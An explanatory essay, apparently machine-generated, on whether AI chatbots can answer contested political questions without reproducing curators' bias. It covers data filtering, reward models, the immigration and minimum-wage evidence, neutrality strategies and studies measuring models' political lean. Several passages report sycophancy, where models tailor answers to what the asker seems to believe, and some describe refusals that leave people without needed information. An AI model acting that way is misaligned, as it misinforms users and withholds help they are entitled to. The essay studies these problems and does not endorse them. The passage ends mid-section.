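# Can AI systems give accurate information on contested political topics without reproducing the bias of those who curate their data?

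## What is curator bias, and where can it enter an AI answer?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text in reply to a request. People ask them whether immigration lowers wages, whether a tax cut pays for itself, or who started a war. The many people who decide what a model learns from and how it should behave have political views, and those views may affect its answers, including ones that sound like plain statements of fact.

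A *contested political question* is one on which large political groups in a society disagree, whether about facts, values or both. A *curator* is a person or AI model that selects, labels, ranks or writes the material another model learns from or the instructions it is given. Curators include employees of AI companies, company owners, paid raters, fact-checkers and the editors of source material. *Curator bias* is a systematic political tilt in curators' choices that the evidence does not justify. Removing pages that falsely claim an election never took place, for example, may tilt the collection, but it isn't curator bias because the evidence justifies it.

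*Accuracy* is the degree to which an answer's factual claims are true and stated with the right level of confidence. *Slant* is a tilt towards one political side in what an answer includes, stresses or concludes, or in how it is worded. An answer can be slanted even when every claim in it is true.

### Does immigration lower wages?

Research on this question is plentiful, and both sides can quote it. The National Academies' *New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016) reports that immigration has a very small effect on the overall wages of native-born Americans over ten years or more. Any wage losses fall mostly on earlier immigrants and native-born workers who did not finish high school.

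Common Dreams (2016), a progressive news site, opened its story on these findings by saying that migrants do not "take" American jobs or lower wages. The review had found a "very small" effect rather than none, and the story mentioned the workers who may lose out only further down. *The New York Times Ignores NAS Findings*, an article by NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration, instead stressed that the review did find lower wages for Americans who compete most directly with immigrants. A chatbot could adopt either emphasis and give an incomplete account, even if each sentence were more or less accurate.

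Later research has not settled the question. Nedoncelle, Marchal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Immigration Affect Native Wages?*, pooled 2,992 estimates from 88 studies and found an average close to zero with a wide spread around it. Part of the spread comes from method. Comparing whole regions measures the total effect on local wages, and tends to give smaller and more positive estimates than comparing workers of similar skill within regions, which measures a relative effect. Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, calculated that immigration between 2000 and 2023 raised the wages of natives with a high school degree or less by 2.6 to 3.4%. That group includes the dropouts whom the National Academies had named as likely losers.

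A good answer has to say that the average effect is close to zero, that economists dispute the effect on the least educated, and that the result depends on what researchers measure. Any of these points could be lost before the answer reaches the reader.

### Choosing the text

Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of words, adjusting it to predict what comes next. Most of the information it can later give about wages comes from this stage. Companies disclose little about the mix of sources they use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed and private datasets, pages from the company's own crawler, some users' chats, AI-written text and physical texts. It doesn't name any news outlets or give the proportion of each source.

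To see how curation works in detail, one has to look at an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model family at the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. After removing duplicates, the team used one program to sort web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and another to score each page for quality. They trained the scoring program on chatbot conversations and explanatory question-and-answer posts as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. They then repeated high-scoring pages in the training text and dropped low-scoring ones. In one illustration, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

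Curators can introduce political bias without considering politics. Suppose think-tank explainers about immigration score well because they read like helpful answers, while angry posts from a meatpacking town score badly. The training data will then contain far more of one view of wages than of the other. Even the amount of political text is a by-product of other goals. Ettinger and colleagues set the topic proportions by training many small models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. The selected mix had much more science and software.

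In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 model, and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. When the team ran the filter on news sources, its scores did not correlate with factuality ratings. The differences between schools are of class and place rather than party, but in the United States education and urban living are related to how people vote.

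Publishers also affect what data AI developers can collect. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A newspaper that blocks crawlers to protect its articles therefore leaves them with a slightly larger share of worse sources, probably unintentionally. However, the labels "reputable" and "misinformation" came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets and is therefore a curator itself. A publisher that blocks crawlers may also still sell its archive, so its articles may reach the model anyway.

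### Example answers, ratings and reward models

A freshly pretrained model continues text but is not very good at answering questions. *Fine-tuning* is further training that shapes how it behaves. In its most direct form, the model learns to imitate example answers written by staff, contractors or another AI model. The writers choose what comes first, what gets a caveat and when to decline. Someone who sincerely believes that the wage question is settled will lead with the near-zero average and leave high-school dropouts to a final clause. From a thousand examples like this, the model may learn the arrangement as well as the facts, and may then use the same arrangement in answers about taxes and policing.

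Bias can next enter through ratings, where a rater compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The rater may be a person, but Ettinger and colleagues relied heavily on other models. They treated a larger model's answers as better than a smaller one's, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, a bias unrelated to politics. But if GPT-4.1 has a political tilt, its ratings can pass that tilt on to another organisation's model, even though that organisation's staff never chose it.

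Because rating is slow, many developers train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the ratings to score answers, and whose scores then help train the chatbot. In the usual version, the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare two accurate answers about wages, one that opens with the average and one that opens with the dropouts, and 60% of them pick the first. The reward model learns to score the first kind only about 0.4 higher. But if the developer trains the chatbot on whichever answer scores higher, the raters' 60–40 preference becomes 100–0 in the training examples. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, which reduces the effect but doesn't reverse it.

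*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses this selection step to test whether bias passes from one model to another. A reward model picks answers from a pool, and a second model trains on them. The reward model's bias may not come only from raters. It usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it can also carry over leanings from the pretraining text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines this source of bias.

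### Rules, standing instructions and searches

Companies also write rules for how a model should behave, and use them to guide raters and judge answers. Rule-writers have to decide, for instance, whether the model should report what most experts think or set out the competing positions. On wages, "economists find little effect on average" and "economists disagree" are both fair descriptions of the 88 studies, but they leave readers with different impressions. Too strong a rule in favour of balance leads to *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), would like companies to state their value systems so that people know what they are using.

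A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. The company that runs the chatbot writes it and can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model. The programmer Simon Willison published a part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt that deals with export controls and a suspension affecting Anthropic's own models. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to treat the controls like any other current political topic, with "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions", and to point to a linked statement for more. The instruction is restrained, but Anthropic is a party to the events and also decides how its chatbot describes them and where it sends readers for more information.

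With *retrieval*, the model looks up web pages or documents to use while answering. Each page's writer has already chosen what to include, a search engine ranks the pages, and the model picks among them. A search on immigration and wages might return *Economic research shows immigration is good for U.S. workers*, a summary by the think tank Equitable Growth that stresses studies finding little or no harm. Or it might return *A Compendium of Recent Academic Work Showing Negative Impacts of Immigration*, a list compiled by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours low immigration. Both draw on real academic work. A model that faithfully summarises the top result will reproduce that writer's selection, and the reader may mistake the summary for the state of the research.

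The last influence is the reader's wording. A reader who asks "Why do immigrants drive down pay?" or "How do immigrants help the economy?" is asking for only half of the evidence. Models are also prone to *sycophancy*, which means adapting the answer to what the asker seems to believe or want to hear. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes from earlier research that slant can shift with the conversation so far and the way the request is set up. According to *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), the language of the question can also amplify a model's preferences between countries. The reader is not a curator in the sense used here, but curators decide how much a model should adapt its answers to the reader.

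### Where a tilt comes from, and when it is not bias

People who complain that a chatbot is biased may mean that the world's text favors one side, that curators have added a bias of their own, or only that they dislike the conclusion. Each complaint needs a different remedy.

The world's text seems to lean left, at least in English. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used AI classifiers to sort samples from the training data of three open model families by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a leaning, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The families' training data did not overlap, so the shared lean probably reflects what people publish online more than any one team's preferences.

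Academic research is part of the text AI systems learn from, and it may itself be biased. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams that had used the same data to ask whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. They reported that researchers' views on immigration influenced their findings. But a reanalysis, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

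The fine-tuning data lean further left than the web. Ceron and colleagues counted 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's example answers, and 4.46 in its preference pairs. The added lean could have come from the people who assembled those datasets, the models that wrote much of the text or the users whose requests they contain. *It's the humans, not the data* likewise traces models' preferences between countries mostly to stages after pretraining. But a lopsided count does not establish curator bias, because it does not measure whether the documents are accurate. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal numbers from each side, and they warn that their comparison of data with models' political stances shows only correlation.

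A conclusion isn't biased merely because it pleases one side. If immigration's average effect on wages is close to zero, reporting that will please supporters of immigration, while reporting evidence of wage losses among high-school dropouts will please opponents. A better test of bias is whether the curators would have accepted evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion. But someone has to judge the quality of that evidence, and their own politics can influence the judgment.

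Whether AI systems can inform people on contested questions without passing on their curators' politics therefore depends on two things. The first is whether anyone can tell accuracy and slant apart, since both depend partly on what an answer mentions. The second is whether training a model to be more accurate also removes its slant. It should reduce slant that comes mainly from false claims. But if the slant comes from selection and emphasis, or from the people who decide which claims count as true, such training could leave it unchanged or even pass it on.

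## Can an answer's accuracy be separated from its political slant?

Accuracy can be separated from political slant in some parts of an answer but not in others. An answer to a political question contains *claims*, which are single statements of fact such as "the US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour in 2021". These claims are a *selection* from a much larger number of true ones, and the answer puts them into particular *words*. It gives some evidence more *weight* than other evidence by calling it strong or weak, or by spending more sentences on it. It may also end in a *verdict* on what people ought to do or think.

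Claims are true or false, even when nobody knows which. Leaving out a fact asserts nothing, so a selection of facts can't be false, but it can easily leave the reader with a false belief. Changing the wording can change the claim itself or only its tone. "Employers would fire 1.4 million people" makes a different claim from "employment would fall by 1.4 million", since employers can also cut jobs by not hiring. "Cost jobs" and "reduce employment" differ only in how they sound. The weight an answer gives each point can be wrong if there is something to compare it with, such as a probability or a count of studies. A verdict like "Congress should raise the minimum wage" rests partly on values, so a fact-checker can't show that it is true, but may be able to show that the reasons behind it are false.

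### One estimate, three answers

In 2021 the US Congress had before it a bill to raise the federal minimum wage in steps to $15 an hour by 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2021), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills, published its analysis as *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*. Its average estimate was that in 2025 employment would be 1.4 million workers (0.9%) lower than without the bill, and that 0.9 million fewer people would be in poverty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the bill would have done, and gets an answer about jobs:

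> The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bill raising the minimum wage to $15 would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers in 2025. Young, less educated people would account for a disproportionate share of the losses, and half of those left jobless would have dropped out of the labor force. The bill would also add $54 billion to federal deficits between 2021 and 2031.

Someone else gets an answer about pay:

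> The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would leave 0.9 million fewer people in poverty in 2025. It would directly affect 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 an hour. Low-wage workers as a group would gain $333 billion between 2021 and 2031, even after subtracting the pay lost through lower employment.

All the figures in both answers come from the same document, and a fact-checker would pass every claim. But the person who read about jobs will probably think the bill was a mistake, while the one who read about pay will wonder why anyone opposed it.

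Advocacy groups gave much the same two answers at the time. *CBO Restates the Obvious*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, led with the 1.4 million jobs and added that workers who kept theirs would see their pay "eroded by higher prices". *CBO analysis confirms that a $15 minimum wage raises earnings*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, led with the $333 billion and with 27 million workers who would benefit. Here the slant has started to make the answers less accurate. The budget agency expected incomes to rise even after inflation for families with workers at or near the minimum, so higher prices would offset only part of the raise. The 27 million combines the 17 million workers below $15 with another 10 million slightly above it. The agency expected many, but not all, of those 10 million to get a raise, and it expected some of the 17 million to be out of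 work. A reader can find both mistakes without having any opinion about the minimum wage, which is fairly good evidence that accuracy and slant are different things.

A more careful chatbot might give a combined answer:

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that raising the minimum wage to $15 would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers in 2025 and leave 0.9 million fewer people in poverty. The jobs figure is very uncertain, as the agency saw a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 2.7 million. Whether the increase was a good idea depends on how much one values each outcome.

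This answer is much better, but some slant remains. It puts the 1.4 million jobs lost next to the 0.9 million people lifted out of poverty, so readers may subtract one from the other and conclude that the bill does more harm than good, even though the two figures count different things. If the answer had compared the 1.4 million with the 17 million workers directly affected, the bill would look much better, with about twelve affected workers for each job lost. The evidence doesn't favour either comparison.

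The 1.4 million figure is the mean of the agency's simulations, while the median (the figure equally likely to be too high or too low) is 1.0 million. The Congressional Budget Office chose to focus on the mean because very large losses were a real possibility and the median takes little account of them. Two years earlier it had worked from median values, which in 2021 would have given a loss of 1.1 million. The switch also helped to make the estimated fall in poverty smaller. None of this was improper, but a chatbot that quotes only one number adopts the agency's choice without telling the reader.

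An answer that relies on a single agency is also selective. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online tool last updated in 2024, acknowledges that findings in the research "vary widely". Many studies find little or no effect on jobs, and many others find substantial losses. A longer answer could include this disagreement, along with the effects on prices and business owners' incomes, but it would still put some facts first and leave others out.

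One word can tilt a summary that reports both sides. The full headline of a *Fortune* news story, *$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs* (Mashayekhi, 2021), also mentioned 900,000 people leaving poverty. But it said the bill "would" cost jobs and only "could" reduce poverty, although the agency that produced both figures offered them as the same kind of estimate. The story's opening sentence treated the two figures alike.

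### Do values get into the facts?

There are several arguments that facts and politics can't be separated even in principle. The most familiar is that facts can't settle questions of value. To decide whether to pass the bill, Congress needs more than the agency's two estimates, because it also has to judge how many lost jobs a given fall in poverty is worth. This is true, but it doesn't show that the claims are biased. It seems to me a reason to keep the verdict separate from the claims.

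A chatbot can leave out the verdict, as Anthropic's instruction to Claude about export controls requires, or make it conditional. For example, it can say that people have a reason to support the bill if they care most about the total pay of low-wage workers, and a reason to oppose it if they care most about young people finding work. Readers can check both claims against the estimates.

A more serious argument is that accepting a factual claim itself requires a value judgment. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, though evidence never completely verifies one. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.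 Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the harm done by asserting it if it is false, and M the harm done by withholding it if it is true. Asserting the claim is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, or in other words when

p > F / (F + M)

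The agency gives a one-half chance that the bill would eliminate more than 1.0 million jobs, its median estimate, and a one-third chance that the loss would be between about zero and 1.0 million. The claim that the bill would reduce employment therefore has about a five in six chance of being true. Two people who agree on all the evidence can still differ on whether to make that claim. Someone who thinks that wrongly making it and wrongly withholding it are equally bad needs only a probability above 1/2, and will say flatly that the bill would reduce employment. Someone who thinks that wrongly making it is ten times worse, because it could keep millions of people on low pay, needs a probability above 10/11 and won't say it.

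Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research. In animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Only a better experiment can reduce both errors. Researchers also risk such errors when they decide which data are sound and which background assumptions to adopt. The choice between mean and median similarly depends on the harm a wrong guess would do. The mean is the best single guess if the harm grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if it grows in proportion to the error.

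This makes curator bias harder to detect. If Rudner is right, even an honest curator could fail the test of accepting equally good evidence for either conclusion, because one mistake might be worse than the other. Political groups often disagree about which mistake is worse.

In the best-known reply, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others accept or reject them. A chatbot can follow this advice by giving the probability of a job loss, about five in six, instead of saying that there will be one. Rudner had anticipated this reply, writing that to report a probability of p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, so a value judgement is still needed. That is true, but the judgement is usually much smaller. Whether to report 80% or 85% matters less to most readers than whether to report that the bill eliminates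 jobs or that nobody has shown that it does.

Douglas's stronger answer is that the public never sees the choices made early in the research. The budget agency judged from past studies that employment was unlikely to respond much less than its median estimate, but could respond much more. A chatbot that faithfully reports the resulting odds also passes on that judgement.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of the argument is sound. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that its defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that value judgements are needed to decide how to act but not what to believe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. A chatbot resembles Steele's adviser more than a laboratory scientist, since it has to summarise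 the evidence in a few sentences for someone who may act on them.

Even if Rudner and Douglas are right, not every use of values is legitimate. Douglas allows values only an indirect role in judging what is true. They can help settle how much evidence is enough, but they are never evidence themselves. Under this limit, a rater may want strong proof before a chatbot repeats an accusation of fraud, but may not mark a true claim as false because it helps a party the rater opposes.

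An answer can drop some loaded words without losing information, such as "enormous", which the Economic Policy Institute used for the bill's benefits, and "lucky", which the Competitive Enterprise Institute used for workers who kept their jobs. Other word choices change the factual claim. "Employment would be 1.4 million lower in an average week" is clumsy but more accurate than "1.4 million people would lose their jobs". The Congressional Budget Office explains that a loss like this could mean a small group is out of work indefinitely, or that a much larger group moves in and out of work and earns more in the weeks when they have it.

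Sometimes no neutral word is available. In these estimates, "poverty" means an income below a federal threshold, so a family that moves from just below it to just above it counts as having escaped poverty. The name "Raise the Wage Act" promotes the bill, but it is the bill's actual name. A chatbot can explain such terms, but not every time it uses them.

### When giving both sides misleads

Giving each side equal space can mislead readers, even when it is meant to cancel the slant left by selection and wording. The standard warning is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), which argued that leading American newspapers had misrepresented climate science by giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural variation explained the warming. Each quotation could be accurate while the article as a whole misled readers about the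 state of the evidence. This false balance is a failure of accuracy as well as a kind of slant, because it leaves readers with the wrong level of confidence in each view.

The minimum-wage estimates show how to check whether an answer gives each outcome the right weight. The Congressional Budget Office accepts that a higher minimum wage can increase employment in limited circumstances, where employers have enough bargaining power to hold wages down, but it thought a loss of jobs about five times as likely as no loss. A chatbot that gave job gains and job losses a paragraph each, without saying how likely each was, would look balanced but give job gains too much weight. When no such probabilities exist to check an answer against, people have to judge whether the question is open at all.

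Teachers face this problem too, and the philosopher of education Michael Hand has proposed an *epistemic criterion* for it. As Warnick and Smith put it in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), a matter should be taught as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it "without the views being contrary to reason". Otherwise the teacher may endorse the correct answer. Hand applies the idea to moral rules in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020). There is decisive reason to accept some rules, such as keeping promises, but the arguments about others, such as not eating meat, are inconclusive. Hand calls it "tantamount to deception" to present rules of the first kind as matters of reasonable disagreement.

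On this view, a question doesn't become open just because large groups disagree about it. Many Americans deny that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but the evidence settles the matter and a chatbot should say who won. Whether the minimum wage should be $15 is an open question. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy have defended a rival approach for some political topics, which treats a question as open if it is a live dispute in politics. This prepares students for the arguments they will meet. It would be a seriously flawed rule for chatbots, because anyone who got enough people to believe a falsehood could turn it into an open question.

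Tillson (2017), one of many critics of Hand's criterion, rejects two of Hand's arguments for it in *When to teach for belief*. The first is that pupils who see a teacher stay neutral on a settled question will conclude that evidence doesn't matter. Tillson replies that they might just as well conclude that the teacher wants them to work it out. The second is that instilling a belief without decisive evidence requires irrational means. Tillson replies that a teacher can persuade someone with reasons that are good but not decisive. Tillson keeps the criterion for *momentous* claims, where being wrong does serious harm, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer.

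Hand judges teachers by whether they intend to persuade. Tillson thinks that teachers can do wrong whatever they intend, for instance by nodding at one pupil's opinion, raising an eyebrow at another's, or slipping into "we believe that". Tillson's view is more useful for AI because it is hard to say what a chatbot intends, but anyone can check which opinions it answers with "that's right" and which with a list of caveats.

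The biggest difficulty is deciding which questions are settled. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, a reply to Hand, warns that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one. One of Hand's own examples could easily cause such a dispute. Hand lists the prohibition of homosexual acts among the rules that people have decisive reason to reject, and many religious believers would say that this is the very point in dispute. Hand defends the criterion again in *Revisited* (2025) against a family of objections, including what Hand calls the "value worry". For AI, it is probably safest to apply the criterion claim by claim, and mainly to factual claims, where people agree more about what would count as decisive evidence. "Is immigration good for the country?" involves some settled facts, some uncertain estimates and a question of values,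 so a chatbot that treats the whole topic as settled or as open will get part of it wrong.

### Neutrality by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully politically neutral, which it defines as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Its philosophical arguments are that neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance; that the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position; that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger; and that nobody can verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Its technical arguments are that people with biases produce and select the training data, and that models generate text partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average can sometimes give a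 biased answer.

These arguments challenge perfect neutrality more than they challenge accuracy. Dai and Xiao (2025) note in *Embracing Contradiction* that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and considered neutrality of effect impossible. It is also undesirable here. An accurate report that a policy eliminates jobs will hurt the policy's supporters, and a chatbot could only avoid that effect by distorting the report. A developer can still aim not to favour either side and apply the same procedure to both.

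Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so they don't conclude that developers should give up on it. In the minimum-wage example, the combined answer isn't neutral, but it is clearly closer to neutral than the answer about jobs or the answer about pay, and we can tell this without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would look like. Smaller differences are harder to judge, because different measures of neutrality can rank the same answers differently. Dai and Xiao would keep several conflicting measures in use because they think each captures something that some group means by "neutrality".

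Fisher and colleagues then describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and compare them on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, but not on accuracy. The right-hand column below adds accuracy.

| Approximation | What happens | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No false claims, but the reader learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Claims may be true but beside the point |
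| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Good if the answer includes the evidence for each view, otherwise a risk of false balance |
| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is biased | Errors remain, and the label may be wrong too |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer, whoever they are | Prevents tailored falsehoods, but everyone may get the same error |
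| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | Harmful on factual questions |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | No direct effect, but outsiders can look for errors |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases coexist | Users can compare answers, but some systems will be wrong |

Refusing to answer can leave people without information they need, such as what their legal rights are. If a model refuses mostly when one side asks, the refusals create a slant. A model that avoids a question without refusing may still seem to take a position. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share. The figure may be correct, but the reader could take it as a recommendation.

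Reflective neutrality and neutrality through diversity make sense for verdicts but not for facts. If a model tells a Democrat that a claim is true and a Republican that it is false, it is being sycophantic and has misinformed one of them. Neutrality through diversity has the same problem because its formal definition requires the variance of different systems' answers to exceed some threshold. On a question with one correct answer, such as who won an election, the variance is zero when every system is right, so the systems could only meet the requirement if some of them were wrong.

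Uniform neutrality is the most useful of the eight for factual claims, if it means giving everyone the same facts. Fisher and colleagues also apply it across topics, so that a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. That is reasonable for questions about feelings, but it would be a bad rule for questions about what the two presidents did, because their records differ and accurate answers must differ too.

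Reasonable pluralism suits open questions, but only if the views it includes are in fact reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tested how several models from 2024 and early 2025 handled different kinds of political question. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave pluralist answers to 99.3% of questions asking for a political opinion, as the team wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave pluralist answers to 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the team wanted a direct answer. The team counted it in GPT-4o's favour that it gave pluralist answers to 82.4% of good-faith questions about political conspiracy theories. Unless those answers also made clear how weak the evidence for the theories was, the team was rewarding false balance. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

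Neutrality and accuracy conflict most directly in the choice of sources. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who wants to represent them equally may have to include worse material. If one side's sources on a topic contain twice as many false claims, a model trained on equal amounts of text from each side will be less accurate on that topic than one trained on sources chosen for reliability. But choosing sources for reliability will look like bias to the side that loses space, and sometimes it will be, because the people rating the sources have let their politics affect the ratings.

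## Do AI systems lean politically, and how much depends on the test?

In most tests, the leading AI models lean somewhat to the left by American standards, but how far they lean depends heavily on the test. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers under one set of conditions and in about 16% under another. Both figures may be right, because the questions and the kind of answer the model could give were different.

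### Political quizzes

The simplest test is to give a model a political quiz written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The website converts the answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Chatbots usually fall in the libertarian-left quarter.

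That position is hard to interpret, partly because the website keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working backwards from the results. Random answers average out at the exact centre of the compass, so a model near the centre may be moderate, or its answers may have little to do with the statements. There is also no reason to think the centre matches the average voter in any particular country.

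Debevc and colleagues then gave the quiz to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They used 300 versions that varied the language (14 in all), instructions, answer format and order of the options, among other things. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but their scores changed a lot with the instructions, language and format, and also changed when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Someone who runs the quiz once can't tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the set-up.

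Some of the statements also measure party politics poorly. Agreeing that "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races", or that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce, counts as right-wing. Many conservatives would reject both, so a model can score as left-wing for opinions that both sides share.

Another flaw pushes scores to the right instead. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements where agreement is the right-wing answer, 20 where it is the left-wing answer and 6 with no political content. If each right-wing answer scores +1 and each left-wing answer −1, a model that agreed with everything would average (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26 to the right. Language models, like people, tend to agree with statements, but that can't explain why the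 models score on the left.

Tests that force a model to choose an answer have a further problem: if the model would normally decline the question, its forced answer shows something about its training but not much about what users see. In an early and widely reported paper on ChatGPT's politics, researchers compared its ordinary answers with those it gave when told to impersonate someone on the left or the right, and concluded that it leaned left. TechSpot later corrected its story on the paper after two Princeton computer scientists objected that the paper tested an outdated model that wasn't part of ChatGPT and relied on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 refused to answer in 84% of cases.

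### Comparing models with voters

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those Americans had given in Pew Research Center surveys, rather than with the quiz's arbitrary centre. The leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal respondents than to those of the public as a whole.

They measured resemblance with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into another. Suppose a question has three options in order. Democrats split 60–30–10 across them, Republicans split 10–30–60, and a model always picks the first. To match the model, 30% of Democrats would have to move one step and 10% two steps, an average of 0.5 steps per person. Republicans would need an average of 1.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.25 for Democrats and 0.75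 for Republicans, so the model is closer to Democrats on this question.

This is an improvement on the quiz because "left" now means "like people who support the Democrats" rather than what a website's author took it to mean in 2001. But a model can resemble one party's voters without being biased towards them, since the evidence may support that party's answer on some questions. The comparison also dates quickly. Törnberg and Schimmel used the same method in 2026 but had to rely on surveys from 2017 to 2021.

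Neither method examines a chatbot's full answers, so the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked readers to judge them. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers in pairs. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral, and those of Elon Musk's company, xAI, as the most left-leaning after OpenAI's.

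Readers can respond to what an answer includes and how it is worded, which multiple-choice tests miss. When asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning. Democrats perceived less slant than Republicans did, but that they perceived any is informative because they had little reason to complain about it.

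However, readers' ratings measure *perceived* slant. Hall acknowledges that an answer that seems neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may not seem neutral. An accurate correction of a popular myth, for example, could look partisan. Readers are also unlikely to notice when an answer omits a fact they have never heard of, so a slanted answer on an obscure tax rule could easily pass as balanced.

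### What changes when the asker is a conservative?

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do something similar, which would be a form of sycophancy. In April 2026 they questioned six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

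Törnberg and Schimmel first asked six models 1,643 questions without saying anything about the asker. These were the 62 Political Compass statements, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,556 questions from Pew's regular surveys. All six models leaned left on all three sets. On the Political Compass, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the models ranged from −1.23 to −0.42. On the survey questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57 to 63% of the time. This modest lean rose to 75 to 82% on the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

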